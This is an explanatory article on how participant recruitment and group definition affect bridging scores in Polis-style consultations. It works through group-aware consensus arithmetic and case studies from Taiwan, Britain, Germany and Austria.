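# How participant selection and group definition shape bridging outcomes

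## What does a bridging process compute, and where do people and groups enter?

Bridging-based ranking methods order statements, posts or proposals so that those with support on both sides of a disagreement come first. Governments, civic groups and online platforms use them to look for common ground in a divided public. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) give the general framework in *Bridging Systems*. They define the goal as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, and say explicitly that people need not end up believing the same things. They contrast bridging with the engagement-based ranking of most social media feeds, which favours whatever is likely to draw clicks, comments and shares, and can therefore reward divisive content.

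Votes don't measure trust, so working systems usually use diverse approval as a proxy. An item counts as bridging when people who would normally disagree both approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn treat this as a heuristic and note that the evidence for its validity is limited. A high bridging score is direct evidence of shared support but only indirect evidence of understanding. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the first implementation to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. The approach became better known through Polis, an open-source platform for large written consultations, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts.

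A majority count does not account for which groups support a statement. Suppose 70 of 100 participants belong to group A and 30 to group B. One statement wins the agreement of 63 people in A and 3 in B, or 66 in total. Another wins 42 in A and 18 in B, or 60 in total. A majority count ranks the first statement higher, but a bridging method ranks the second higher because 60 percent of each group agrees with it, while only 10 percent of group B agrees with the first. The bridging outcome is the set or ranking of statements that a process selects because their support crosses group lines. It depends on who the 100 participants are and what puts a person in A or B, both of which are decided before any calculation.

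### One statement's path through Polis

Polis had its first large test in national policymaking in 2015, in a Taiwanese public consultation process named vTaiwan. The method paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), written by the platform's developers, describes a vTaiwan conversation about whether and how Uber should operate. One idea from that conversation, that drivers should have to carry liability insurance, is easy to follow from start to finish.

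A bridging process begins when the convener, meaning whoever runs it, recruits participants. In Taiwan, the conveners invited taxi and Uber drivers through their own groups and reached other citizens through social media posts, including Facebook advertisements meant to draw people from a wider range of places and genders. Close to 2,000 people took part.

The first arrivals need something to vote on, so the convener usually writes some seed statements in advance. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with 100 or more participants and found a median of 23 seed statements per conversation. Participants can then add their own short statements, and the insurance idea could have entered either way. In the Uber conversation, about 100 people submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repeated a sentiment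 already present, leaving 98.

Polis shows each participant one statement at a time, with no reply threads, and the participant can agree, disagree or pass. Few participants see every statement. Across Gelauff's conversations, the median number of statements was 128 and the median number of votes per participant was 32.5.

Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement is +1, a disagreement is −1 and a pass is 0. If a participant never saw a statement, Polis fills the empty cell with the average of the votes that statement received. The analysis excludes participants who cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants in Taiwan.

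Each participant is now a row of 98 numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the rows differ most, then a second direction at right angles to it, and places every participant on the resulting two-dimensional map. People who voted alike land close together. The axes do not represent any particular statement or variable, as the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* points out, and any name for them is an interpretation made afterwards. In the Uber conversation, the first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22 percent of the variance in the votes. The second, which seemed to follow attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2 percent, so the map showed a little over a quarter of the variance.

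Filling empty cells with averages pulls people who voted on few statements towards the middle of the map. Polis pushes them back out by multiplying their coordinates by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number on which participant p voted. Somebody who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far from the centre as they would have been. Small and colleagues call the treatment of missing data somewhat ad hoc.

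The k-means algorithm then groups the participants. It places k centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. Polis runs this for several small values of k and favours the grouping whose clusters are tightest and furthest apart. The Uber participants fell into two groups, one that supported ride-hailing apps and one that opposed them. The algorithm found these groups from the votes alone, without data on who drove a taxi.

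Finally, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement, and combines these estimates into one score per statement. The convener can sort the report by that score to see the highest-scoring statements first. Compulsory liability insurance had strong support in both groups. The claim that taxi drivers have bad manners did not, because the group opposed to Uber tended to reject it. Members of that group did accept that taxi service could improve.

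Recruitment determines which rows the matrix has, and seeding and moderation determine which columns it has. Grouping determines which rows count as one side in the score. Changing the rows, or how they are divided, can raise or lower the insurance statement's score even if its wording stays the same.

### Two ways to score a statement

Polis uses group-aware consensus (GAC), which the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the platform's public documentation, presents under that other name as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority". For a statement s it is the product, over all groups g, of the estimated probability that a member of the group agrees:

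GAC(s) = ∏ over g of P(agree | g, s)

The estimate for each group, in the original definition by Small and colleagues, is

P(agree | g, s) = (1 + number of agree votes in g) / (2 + number of all votes in g)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme value. Nine agreements from ten votes give 0.83, while ninety from a hundred give 0.89. A pass counts as a vote, so it increases the denominator and lowers the estimate just as a disagreement does. The averages that fill the empty cells affect the map and therefore the groups, but this formula counts only votes that people cast.

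Max-min agreement is simpler. It is the agreement rate in the group that agrees least:

max-min(s) = minimum over g of a(s, g)

where a(s, g) is the share of group g that agrees with s. Conveners have used it mainly on Remesh, a commercial platform for collective dialogues, in which participants answer open questions in writing and then vote on each other's answers. Remesh also has a mostly empty matrix, and it predicts the missing votes with a statistical model before computing the shares, so an agreement rate at that stage is partly a forecast.

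A statement with estimated agreement of 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B has a GAC of 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and a max-min agreement of 0.80. The GAC is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both agree, not a share of the participants. The plain majority figure also depends on the sizes of the groups. It is 0.85 if the groups are equal, 0.89 if A has nine people for every one in B, and 0.81 if those proportions are reversed. The two bridging scores are the same in all three cases. Recruiting more people to the larger group therefore gives it no advantage in either score, provided that the recruits vote like its existing members and the groups themselves stay the same.

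The two scores can also rank statements differently. A second statement with rates of 0.98 and 0.78 has a higher GAC than the first (0.76 versus 0.72), because the higher agreement in A outweighs the slightly lower agreement in B, but its max-min agreement is lower (0.78 versus 0.80). GAC also depends on the number of groups. If a third group agreed with the first statement at a rate of 0.80, its GAC would fall from 0.72 to 0.58 while its max-min agreement stayed at 0.80. A GAC of 0.6 therefore indicates weaker agreement in a conversation with two groups than in one with four.

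Max-min agreement has its own weakness, because a single reluctant group determines the score, no matter how small that group is. Both measures count only agreement, so a platitude can score as well as a substantive compromise. Konya and colleagues warn that agreement across a divide is usually easier to find on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones.

### Kinds of sample and kinds of group

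The Uber conversation had a self-selected sample, made up of people who answered an open invitation. Targeted advertising can influence who joins such a sample but cannot determine its make-up. For a quota sample, organizers recruit people, usually from a panel paid to take surveys, until the sample reaches set shares of age, gender or other traits. In a random draw, also known as sortition, organizers invite people chosen by chance, as with a jury. Ovadya and Thorburn describe sortition as the basis of mini-publics, the small citizens' panels that have deliberated on abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France.

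Quota samples and random draws both aim at a representative sample, one that matches a population. The term is informative only if the matched traits are named. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, recruited Americans through the paid panel Prolific and balanced them against the census. Their participants were close to the national figures on age and gender, but only 7 percent were Hispanic, compared with 19 percent in the census figures they used. As a group, the participants were also more excited and less concerned about AI than the general public. This difference in attitudes could matter a good deal because the subject was how AI assistants should behave.

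Groups come in two kinds. Inferred groups, or latent clusters, are sets of participants that an algorithm puts together because they voted alike, as Polis did with the supporters and opponents of Uber. Stipulated groups are fixed in advance by a known trait such as party, nationality or age. The software does not settle which kind is right. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups and that they need not come from an algorithm at all. (Community Notes does without separate groups and places raters and notes along a scale of disagreement.)

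Stipulating groups also takes judgement. In 2024 Konya and colleagues ran dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. The organisers chose three groups (Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza) because a two-way split risked marginalising the Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either side. Each of the ten joint statements they published had at least 84 percent agreement in every group. The participants were self-selected and all worked in peacebuilding, so, as the organisers stress, the figure can't be generalised to Israelis and Palestinians as a whole.

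The American dialogues on AI assistants used many more groups, defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, so each person belonged to several. Of all participants, 78 percent supported the final guidelines on vaccine information. The bridging figure was the lowest support in any group, which was 72 percent, among Republicans. If the organisers had defined groups by gender alone, the same votes would have produced a bridging figure of 75 percent, the level of support among women.

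A convener can combine any sample with any kind of group, and all four combinations in the table have occurred. Gelauff mentions the case in the lower left cell, in which the AI company Anthropic used Polis with a representative sample of roughly a thousand US adults to draft principles for a language model.

| | Inferred groups | Stipulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selected sample | The vTaiwan conversation on Uber, described by Small and colleagues | The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilder dialogues of Konya and colleagues |
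| Sample recruited to match a population | Collective Constitutional AI, run by Anthropic on Polis | The US dialogues on AI assistants of Konya and colleagues, with a quota sample |

Participants and group definitions can be chosen independently, but their effects can still interact. With stipulated groups, changing the participants can alter the agreement rates within each group, but a Republican stays in the Republican group regardless of who else takes part. With inferred groups, the participants' votes also determine how people are grouped. If few taxi drivers had joined the Uber conversation, the algorithm might have found a different main division, for instance between people who wanted strict regulation and people who wanted little. The insurance requirement would then have needed support from a different pair of groups.

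## Which changes in who takes part alter the result, and which do not?

An example with an invented town and invented figures shows how each change in participation affects the formula's result. The town asks its residents about ride-hailing apps. Group A likes the apps, and group B sides with the taxi drivers. One statement proposes that the app companies should set their own fares, and 95 percent of A and 30 percent of B agree with it. Its group-aware consensus (GAC) is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The calculations omit the small correction in the Polis formula (the added 1 and 2) except where it matters.

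### More people who vote like the rest of their group

Suppose 1,000 residents take part. With 500 from each group, overall support for the fares statement is 62.5 percent. With 900 from A and 100 from B, it is 88.5 percent, but the GAC is 0.285 in both cases. The GAC multiplies the groups' agreement rates, and doubling the members of A doubles both its agreements and its votes, which leaves its rate unchanged. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), a comparison of ways to choose statements for a debate, also measures consensus by the approval share in each political group rather than by a head count.

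This arithmetic supports the claim that bridging resists mobilisation. If the app companies wrote to their customers and brought in 4,000 supporters on top of the original 500 participants from each group, a contested proposal would appear to have overwhelming support in a majority count. Its GAC would stay the same, because the newcomers would not have persuaded anyone in group B.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says that if 2,000 people mobilise to vote in exactly the same way on Polis, "their group doesn't grow", and they still have to convince the significant minorities. In another interview, Tang says 5,000 such people would show up as a single dot on the map. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, the documentation of another consultation tool, says that groups get equal weight regardless of their size. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* argues that a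 large turnout from one camp is valuable, because the organisers may know less about that camp's views than they think.

The Uber conversation, as Tang describes it, used a different rule from GAC. The larger group made up 60 percent of participants and the smaller 40 percent, and a statement needed 80 percent support overall to reach the agenda, which equals all of the larger group plus half of the smaller. At 80/20 the threshold would have been 90 percent. The rule stops a large group from carrying a proposal alone, but group size still matters because few groups are unanimous. If 95 percent of the larger group agrees, the smaller group must agree at a rate of 57.5 percent when the split is 60/40, and at 95 percent when it is 90/10. Mobilisation by the larger group would therefore make every proposal harder to pass, without getting that group's favourites through.

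The designer of a score chooses how much group size counts. In their work on American views of AI assistants, Konya and colleagues propose a general score with an exponent on group size. With an exponent of 1, the score equals overall agreement, which is 0.885 for the fares statement with 900 people from A and 100 from B. With an exponent of one half, the groups are weighted by the square roots of their sizes, 30 and 10, and the score is 0.79. With an exponent of 0, the groups count equally and the score is their plain average, 0.625. Another parameter shifts weight towards the group that agrees least, and at its extreme the score becomes max-min agreement.

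Size still affects how precise the score is. If the participants from B were a random draw from all taxi supporters, the margin of error on B's 30 percent would be about 4 points with 500 votes and 9 points with 100. With 100 votes, the GAC could plausibly lie between 0.20 and 0.37. In practice the margin would be wider, since few participants vote on every statement.

### A whole group stays away

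Suppose the taxi supporters ignore the invitation and all 1,000 participants belong to A. Polis divides participants into two to five groups, as Gelauff documents, so it has to split A, perhaps into people who care most about price and people who care most about convenience. Both subgroups agree with the fares statement at a rate of 0.95, so the GAC is 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The proposal therefore looks like common ground, even though most taxi supporters oppose it.

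A statement that nearly all participants support will score well however the algorithm groups them. If two equal halves agree with it at an average rate of 0.95, the most uneven possible split is 1.00 in one half and 0.90 in the other, and the GAC is still 0.90.

The report does not show whether anyone is missing. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the account of Anthropic's experiment with Polis, explains that a GAC of 1 means all members of all groups agree. But "all groups" includes only groups found among the people who took part.

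If the organisers had stipulated the groups beforehand and included taxi supporters as one of them, they would have seen that the group was empty. The correction in the Polis formula would set the empty group's agreement with every statement at one half, (1 + 0)/(2 + 0), giving the fares statement a GAC of about 0.48. The ranking would still depend on A alone, because the same factor of one half would apply to every statement.

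A demographic quota can restore the missing group if the trait it controls correlates with the opinion. A quota for occupation would bring in taxi drivers, but organisers could fill quotas for age and gender exactly and still recruit nobody who opposes the apps.

### Only the moderates in a group take part

Absence is harder to notice when only part of a group is missing. Suppose that 40 percent of B are moderates, who agree with the fares statement at a rate of 0.60, and the rest are firm opponents, who agree at a rate of 0.10. Together they produce B's overall rate of 0.30. If only the moderates take part, B's rate is 0.60 and the GAC doubles to 0.57. If only the firm opponents take part, the GAC drops to 0.095. The same town can therefore produce scores that differ by a factor of six, even with the same two groups and the same number of participants in each. If all the moderates take part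 but only half of the firm opponents do, the GAC still rises to about 0.37.

A score that ignores group size is especially sensitive to who is selected from small groups. In the earlier case with 900 people from A and 100 from B, swapping ten members of B who disagree for ten who agree raises overall support by one point, from 88.5 to 89.5 percent, but raises the GAC by a third, from 0.285 to 0.38. One changed vote in B changes the GAC almost thirty times as much as one changed vote in A.

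This gives a campaign a reason to enter the opposing group instead of enlarging its own. Polis infers group membership from votes, so 50 app supporters could vote like B on everything except the fares statement. If the algorithm placed them in B, 80 of its 150 members would agree with that statement, and the GAC would rise to 0.51. Ovadya and Thorburn expect adversaries to use fake or manipulated accounts against bridging systems, and leave open whether these systems are more or less vulnerable than existing ranking algorithms. The Computational Democracy Project says that many ways of gaming Polis would be trivial to detect in the data, but doesn't list them, to avoid an arms race. An organiser might well spot 50 accounts with nearly identical votes, though moderates who turned up on their own would not leave that pattern.

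Demographic quotas do little about this kind of selection, because a quota for taxi drivers, for example, doesn't control which drivers come. In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang describes a more careful recruitment procedure in Taiwan. Organisers text about 200,000 random phone numbers, then draw a stratified random sample from the people who volunteer, so that known traits are balanced. But if firm opponents ignore the text more often than moderates of the same age and gender, B's agreement rate will still be too high. Konya and colleagues' American sample was balanced on age and gender but still differed from the public in attitude.

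### Group sizes change the groups themselves

So far A and B have remained the two groups whatever the turnout. This is an assumption when the groups are inferred, because the algorithm looks for the largest differences among the people present, and the size of each side affects how large a difference appears.

Take two camps a distance d apart, with shares p and 1 − p of the participants. Members of the camp with share p lie (1 − p)d from the overall average, and members of the other camp lie pd from it on the opposite side. The variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average, is

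p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

PCA uses the direction with the most variance as the main axis of the map. For a given distance between two camps, the variance between them is highest when the camps are equal in size, and it falls to zero as one of them disappears.

Suppose the residents also disagree about bus subsidies, with half of A and half of B on each side. The camps on the apps are 2 units apart, and the camps on bus subsidies are 1.5 units apart. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone in a camp has the same view on the question that divides it from the other camp.

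| Participants from A and B | Variance from the apps | Variance from buses | Main axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 | 0.25 × 2.25 ≈ 0.56 | Apps |
| 90/10 | 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 | 0.25 × 2.25 ≈ 0.56 | Buses |

The axes swap once A makes up more than about 83 percent of participants, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the algorithm then returns two groups, they are the supporters and opponents of bus subsidies. Each group has nine members from A for every one from B, so each agrees with the fares statement at a rate of 0.885. The app companies' campaign therefore succeeds in raising the statement's GAC, from 0.285 to 0.78.

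A group-based score is therefore independent of group size only while the groups stay the same. Tang's 5,000 identical voters would share one dot on the map, but PCA would count all 5,000 when computing the map's axes.

The score could also fall. The map has two dimensions, so the second axis would still show the disagreement over the apps, and the algorithm might return four groups, one for each combination of views. The GAC of the fares statement would then be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 ≈ 0.08, compared with 0.78 when the same votes were split into two groups.

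The formula implies that the axes can swap, but not how often real conversations come near the tipping point. Taiwan's Uber conversation was probably not close, since its main axis captured about three and a half times as much variance as the next. If the main axis reflected only the distance between the two camps, and the split was 60/40 as Tang reports, the smaller camp would have had to shrink to about 7 percent of participants before the axes swapped. Small and colleagues attribute the weakness of the regulation axis to participants' general support for regulation. This fits the formula, because a question on which most people are on the same side contributes little variance.

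Groups can also change while a conversation is running. An interview on archive.tw describes four initial groups in the Uber conversation (Uber drivers, taxi drivers, Uber passengers and other passengers), which merged as participants proposed and voted on more moderate statements. A late surge of newcomers could instead create an additional group. Suppose 85 percent of group A and 85 percent of group B agree with a statement, giving it a GAC of 0.72. If a campaign brings in people distinctive enough to form a third group, and only 5 percent of them agree, the GAC falls to 0.04. The Computational Democracy Project says the score is meant to let even one small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly. This protects minorities, but it could also let an organised campaign block a statement.

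The project also warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) lists "fair clustering" among the problems to be solved. The task is to find groups that fairly represent participants' attitudes when many of their votes are missing.

Quotas prevent an axis swap only if they keep the two camps close enough in size. A representative sample may not do that. In a town where 90 percent of residents support the apps, a representative sample would make buses the main axis. Organisers who wanted agreement between A and B to count would have to recruit extra taxi supporters or give their votes more weight when drawing the map.

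### Absent people write no statements

All these calculations assume that somebody wrote the fares statement. In the median conversation Gelauff analysed, the convener's seed statements made up only 17.6 percent of the final set, and participants wrote most of the rest. A proposal that nobody submits has no score, so we cannot infer from its absence how much support it would have had. A taxi driver might have suggested that app drivers should pass the same vehicle inspection as taxis. If 85 percent of each group had agreed, the suggestion would have had a GAC of 0.72, far above that of the fares statement.

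Few participants write statements, so a small group can take part without contributing any. Gelauff found that 15.8 percent of participants had submitted a statement. If ten taxi supporters took part and each had that chance of writing one, the probability that none did would be 18 percent. In the Uber conversation, only about 5 percent of participants wrote statements, which would raise the probability to 60 percent.

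A group's absence also affects what the others write. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* reports that people who see the map of groups try to draft comments that will win votes from both sides of a divide. If the taxi supporters are not on the map, nobody has a reason to look for wording they could accept. In Gelauff's data, 84.2 percent of participants' approved statements won majority agreement, compared with 70.1 percent of opening seeds. The reason is unclear from the data, but it may be partly that Polis shows popular statements more often.

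Group size directly affects how often Polis shows each statement. The software sets a statement's priority partly by the square of its agreement rate among all participants, not within each group. With 900 people from A and 100 from B, the fares statement has an overall rate of 0.885. A statement with the opposite pattern, 30 percent in A and 95 percent in B, has a rate of 0.365. If the two statements are otherwise equal, Polis is about six times as likely to show the one that A prefers. With groups of equal size, neither statement would have an advantage. This does not apply to every conversation, because Gelauff found that Polis gave all statements the same priority until January 2018, and that a bug made it do so again between March 2025 and July 2026.

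The result also depends on when people take part. Small and colleagues point out that early participants do not see later statements unless they return, and Gelauff found that only about 8.5 percent came back for a second session. If the taxi supporters arrive in the last few days, most of A will never vote on their proposals. Suppose five people from each group see a late proposal and all ten agree. With the correction in the Polis formula, each group's estimated agreement is 6/7 and the GAC is 0.73. The late proposal ranks below an early statement with 95 percent agreement among 200 voters in each group, which scores 0.89.

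The people who write statements also influence the grouping. Agree and disagree votes are 2 apart in the matrix, so two camps that vote in opposite ways on m statements have a squared distance of 4m between them. If the camps are equal in size, that disagreement contributes a variance of m. Ten divisive statements about the apps and twenty about buses would make buses the main axis, even with 500 participants from A and 500 from B. A group that writes many statements about disagreements among its members can change the main axis without adding participants.

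Quotas make it more likely that someone from an under-represented group will write a statement, but they can't guarantee it. The table compares the five cases. Each starts from the fares statement, with 500 participants from each group and a GAC of 0.285.

| Illustrative change in who takes part | Result | Do demographic quotas help? |
|---|---|---|
| More people from A join and vote like its other members, and the groups stay the same | GAC stays at 0.285 | The score does not need them, though enough people from B must vote for a precise estimate |
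| B stays away and the algorithm splits A | GAC rises to 0.90 | Yes, if they cover a trait that goes along with B's views, such as occupation |
| Only B's moderates take part | GAC rises to 0.57 | Very little, unless moderation varies with a trait in the quota |
| A grows to 90 percent and buses become the main axis | GAC rises to 0.78 with two groups | Only if they keep A below about 83 percent, which a sample matching a 90/10 population would not |
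| People who would have written statements are absent | Their proposals have no score | Partly, since they bring in possible authors but cannot make them write |

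## What is known from comparing volunteers with recruited samples?

The calculations so far show how much a change in participation could move a bridging score, but not how much it does in practice. To find out, researchers would put the same question to an open call and a recruited sample, with the same seed statements and moderation, and compare the two rankings. They would also need a second recruited sample to measure how much rankings vary between samples recruited in the same way. Only a difference larger than that variation would count as an effect of volunteering.

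A search found no study comparing volunteers with recruited samples. Gelauff's review of research on Polis lists several comparisons, but none varied recruitment. Two of them compare platforms. A third, a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), used one nationally representative sample to compare summaries produced by different algorithms. Participants felt better represented by summaries from a computational social choice method than by those from Polis.

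The available evidence comes from conversations that used different recruitment methods. The conversations also differ in country, topic, year and payment, so nobody can confidently attribute a difference in their results to recruitment. They are more useful for showing what each kind of sample misses.

### A paid sample in Britain

In June 2020 the British think tank Demos ran a week-long Polis conversation about the use of personal data in political campaigns, commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group. Smith, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Polis & the Political Process*, call it the first use of Polis anywhere with a nationally representative sample. The Computational Democracy Project's *DEMOS pairs Polis with nationwide representative sampling* repeats the claim only by quoting Demos.

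Demos recruited participants through the survey company Dynata, with targets for age, region, gender and social class. They received a small payment. They answered a demographic survey, went to Polis to vote, and then returned to the survey site. Of the 1,215 people who took part, 997 returned successfully and made up the sample. Demos discarded the votes of the other 218 but kept the statements they wrote.

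The Demos participants were a quota sample of people who had agreed to take surveys, so they were partly self-selected too. In such an opt-in, or non-probability, sample, people who never sign up have no chance of selection, and the usual margin of error has no firm basis because it assumes a random draw. But people who sign up for paid surveys have not volunteered because of one topic. Almost a third of the Demos participants agreed that "I have no strong views on this subject", and an open call about campaign data would probably have missed most of them.

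The weighting gives some idea of the errors that remained. Demos counted some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the totals matched the population on the four quota traits and on income, education and past votes.

| Trait | Did Demos set a quota? | People before weighting | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 34 | Yes | 316 | 313 |
| Women | Yes | 505 | 500 |
| Working-class social grades | Yes | 453 | 452 |
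| University degree | No | 403 | 270 |
| Voted Remain in the EU referendum | No | 440 | 390 |

The sample was within a few people of its targets on these three quota traits. Education had no quota, and 40 percent of participants had a degree, compared with 27 percent after weighting. To correct this, graduates' answers needed an average weight of about two-thirds, and non-graduates' answers about 1.2. The American dialogues on AI assistants, which also used a paid panel, similarly had too few Hispanic participants.

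Weighting can correct an imbalance in a trait that the organisers measured, such as education, but not in an attitude that nobody measured. Correcting for education also assumes that graduates who join panels think like graduates who don't.

The timing of the weighting also matters in a bridging process. Smith and colleagues exported the votes from Polis and then filtered and weighted them, so Polis appears to have formed its groups from the unweighted votes, including those of the 218 people whom Demos later dropped. The largest group had 404 of the 997 participants, or 40.5 percent, but the published figure is 38 percent, presumably because of the weighting. The weights changed the group's reported size but not its membership. The published results don't show whether the map would have looked different if graduates had made up 27 percent of the voters instead of 40 percent.

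Another flaw in the recruitment, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge, is that Dynata recruited younger people first. The conversation opened with 13 seed statements and grew to 48 as moderators accepted more from participants, so people who arrived early had fewer to vote on. Participants aged 25 to 34 cast 29 votes on average, compared with 38 for those aged 35 to 54.

Smith and colleagues did not weight each statement separately. If, for example, half of the participants under 35 never saw a late statement and everyone else voted on it, people under 35 would make up 19 percent of its voters, although they were 32 percent of the sample. A ranking of early and late statements would then compare the opinions of groups with different age mixes.

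Arriving early also made it easier to get a statement accepted, because fewer points had already been made. Moderators accepted 4.9 statements for every 100 participants aged 25 to 34 and 1.6 for every 100 aged 35 to 44. They accepted 3.6 per 100 middle-class participants and 1.9 per 100 working-class participants, although the two classes had submitted constructive statements at almost the same rate. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that the moderators, who were both in the younger age range, were prejudiced. Moderators accepted only 35 statements in all, so each of these rates is based on a handful of statements.

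The moderators rejected 95 percent of the 659 submissions, and more than half of the 659 were unintelligible or irrelevant. Conveners approved about 38 percent of participants' statements across the conversations for which Gelauff gives approval figures. Moderation policies differ, so the gap is weak evidence about the participants. Still, it is consistent with what one would expect when a convener pays people to discuss a subject that interests them little. Smith and colleagues accept that a sample meant to resemble the nation will include some people who don't take the exercise seriously.

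### What an open call can represent

Aufstehen ("Stand Up"), a left-wing movement founded in Germany in 2018, held the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, with 33,547 participants. It used Polis to ask its early supporters what the movement should stand for. Volunteers were the right people to ask because the movement wanted the views of those who had joined it. A statement that scored well across the groups in this conversation had bridged a divide within the movement, but that is not evidence that it would bridge a divide between the movement and other Germans.

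The number of participants doesn't change that. If the 33,547 had been a random draw, the margin of error on a result near 50 percent would have been about half a point, compared with three points for 997 people. But the more precise result would still describe Aufstehen's supporters. A much smaller sample that included the movement's opponents would have been more useful for learning what German voters in general thought.

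Taiwan's Uber conversation was also open, but its conveners knew the main dispute and recruited people from both sides. The sample did not match Taiwan's population on any named trait, but it may have been better for a bridging score on ride-hailing than a national sample of the same size, which would have included few taxi drivers. This is a judgement about the design, since nobody ran a national sample for comparison.

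### An open conversation beside a randomly selected assembly

Austria came closest to running both a recruited and a volunteer process on the same subject. In 2022 it held a national citizens' assembly on climate policy, the Klimarat. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *The Klimarat in Austria*, a stratified lottery chose 100 people, of whom 84 committed to serve over six weekends. On the fourth weekend the members drafted statements on energy, housing, mobility, food and consumption, which the organisers used to seed five Polis conversations open to anyone in the country.

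Paice and Rausch helped run these conversations and describe the publicity for them in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*. Austria's largest tabloid put the vote on its front page, a national radio station promoted it, and invitations went out through networks of small-town mayors. The campaigner behind the petition that had led to the assembly also told her own network. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part. According to web traffic figures, about 3,500 of 6,267 users (56 percent) were in Vienna, which has little more than a fifth of Austria's population.

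Polis sorted the participants in each conversation into two groups, and the larger group always favoured stronger climate measures. In the housing conversation, that group had 904 members and the more sceptical group had 357. Paice and Rausch think that people who wanted climate action were probably more interested in taking part, and that the groups' relative sizes would have been quite different in a representative sample. The Computational Democracy Project checked the conversations and found no distortion by bots or coordinated voting, so the imbalance probably came from ordinary differences in interest. The organisers collected no demographic data, so it is unknown how far the participants differed from the wider population.

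One housing statement shows how much the imbalance could matter. It expressed willingness to accept radical climate measures, even if they changed one's own way of life. In the larger group 76 percent agreed, and in the smaller group 71 percent disagreed, so at most 29 percent of the smaller group could have agreed. If everyone in both groups had voted, overall support would have been between 54 and 63 percent, a clear majority. If the groups had also been equal in size, with their rates of agreement unchanged, it would have been between 38 and 53 percent. The GAC is at most 0.76 × 0.29 ≈ 0.22 in either case.

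Paice and Rausch argue that the map of opinion is informative whatever the exact proportions. The arithmetic partly supports this, because a bridging score would not have identified this statement as common ground. But the score depends on which sceptics took part. Those who visited a climate assembly's website and stayed to vote may have been milder or angrier than other sceptics, and the votes don't show which.

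Some members of the assembly also objected that they could not tell how representative the voters were. For the *Evaluation Report of the Austrian Climate Citizens' Assembly*, Buzogány, Ehs and colleagues (2022) interviewed people involved in the process. In the passage that Paice and Rausch quote from the evaluation, members praise the idea of involving the public but judge the Polis exercise "exclusively critically". Lack of time contributed to this, because on the fifth weekend the working groups had less than four hours for both the Polis results and the scientists' comments on their drafts, and many gave priority to the scientists. Still, the complaint about representativeness shows that the people an open call is meant to inform may discount its result.

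The assembly and the open conversations reached different results on some subjects. The themes that divided Polis participants included speed limits, a climate commission, climate in school curricula and restrictions on advertising. The assembly recommended measures on all four, and none of its 93 final recommendations drew more than nine serious objections.

The assembly's rule for objections makes this an unsound comparison between volunteers and a random sample. Members could raise a serious objection only if a recommendation contradicted the goal of climate neutrality by 2040 or the assembly's own manifesto, so someone who thought a speed limit's drawbacks outweighed its benefits had no ground for objecting. The assembly had also spent five weekends on the subject by then, and the recommendations were worded differently from the Polis statements.

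In the open conversations, the organisers labelled the assembly's statements as coming from the assembly, and for a time they used a function meant for demographic questions to move them to the front of the queue. Paice and Rausch believe this slightly skewed the grouping.

The assembly's members also differed from the general public, so they were not a neutral standard for judging the volunteers. Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues surveyed both groups for their *Evaluation Report of the Austrian 'Klimarat'* (2022). When members registered on the first day, before they had heard any lectures, 96 percent were very or rather worried about climate change. On average, they were more worried than the public, more convinced that humans cause climate change and more interested in politics, and a larger share had already contacted a politician or worked in a party.

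Praprotnik and colleagues can't tell whether members were already this worried before they were invited. Even so, their figures suggest that a lottery has limited control over who takes part, because the people it selects still decide whether to spend six weekends taking part. In Austria, the open conversations and the assembly both seem to have over-represented people who cared about the climate, so comparing them could understate the effect of volunteering.

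Many Austrians also had no real opportunity to volunteer. When the assembly ended, 44 percent of the public said they had not heard of it.

### People who arrive but never join a group

Recruitment determines who opens the page. Polis then selects further among those people by requiring at least seven votes, unless someone has voted on every available statement or the conversation is very small.

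Gelauff has the best data on this stage. He searched the web for Polis conversations with downloadable votes and found 271 with usable data. He kept the 119 that had at least 100 participants, a clear start and finish, and no other problems in the data. Together they contain about 6.5 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and ran for 11 days. The collection includes only conversations with public data, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them, so it is not a random sample of Polis conversations.

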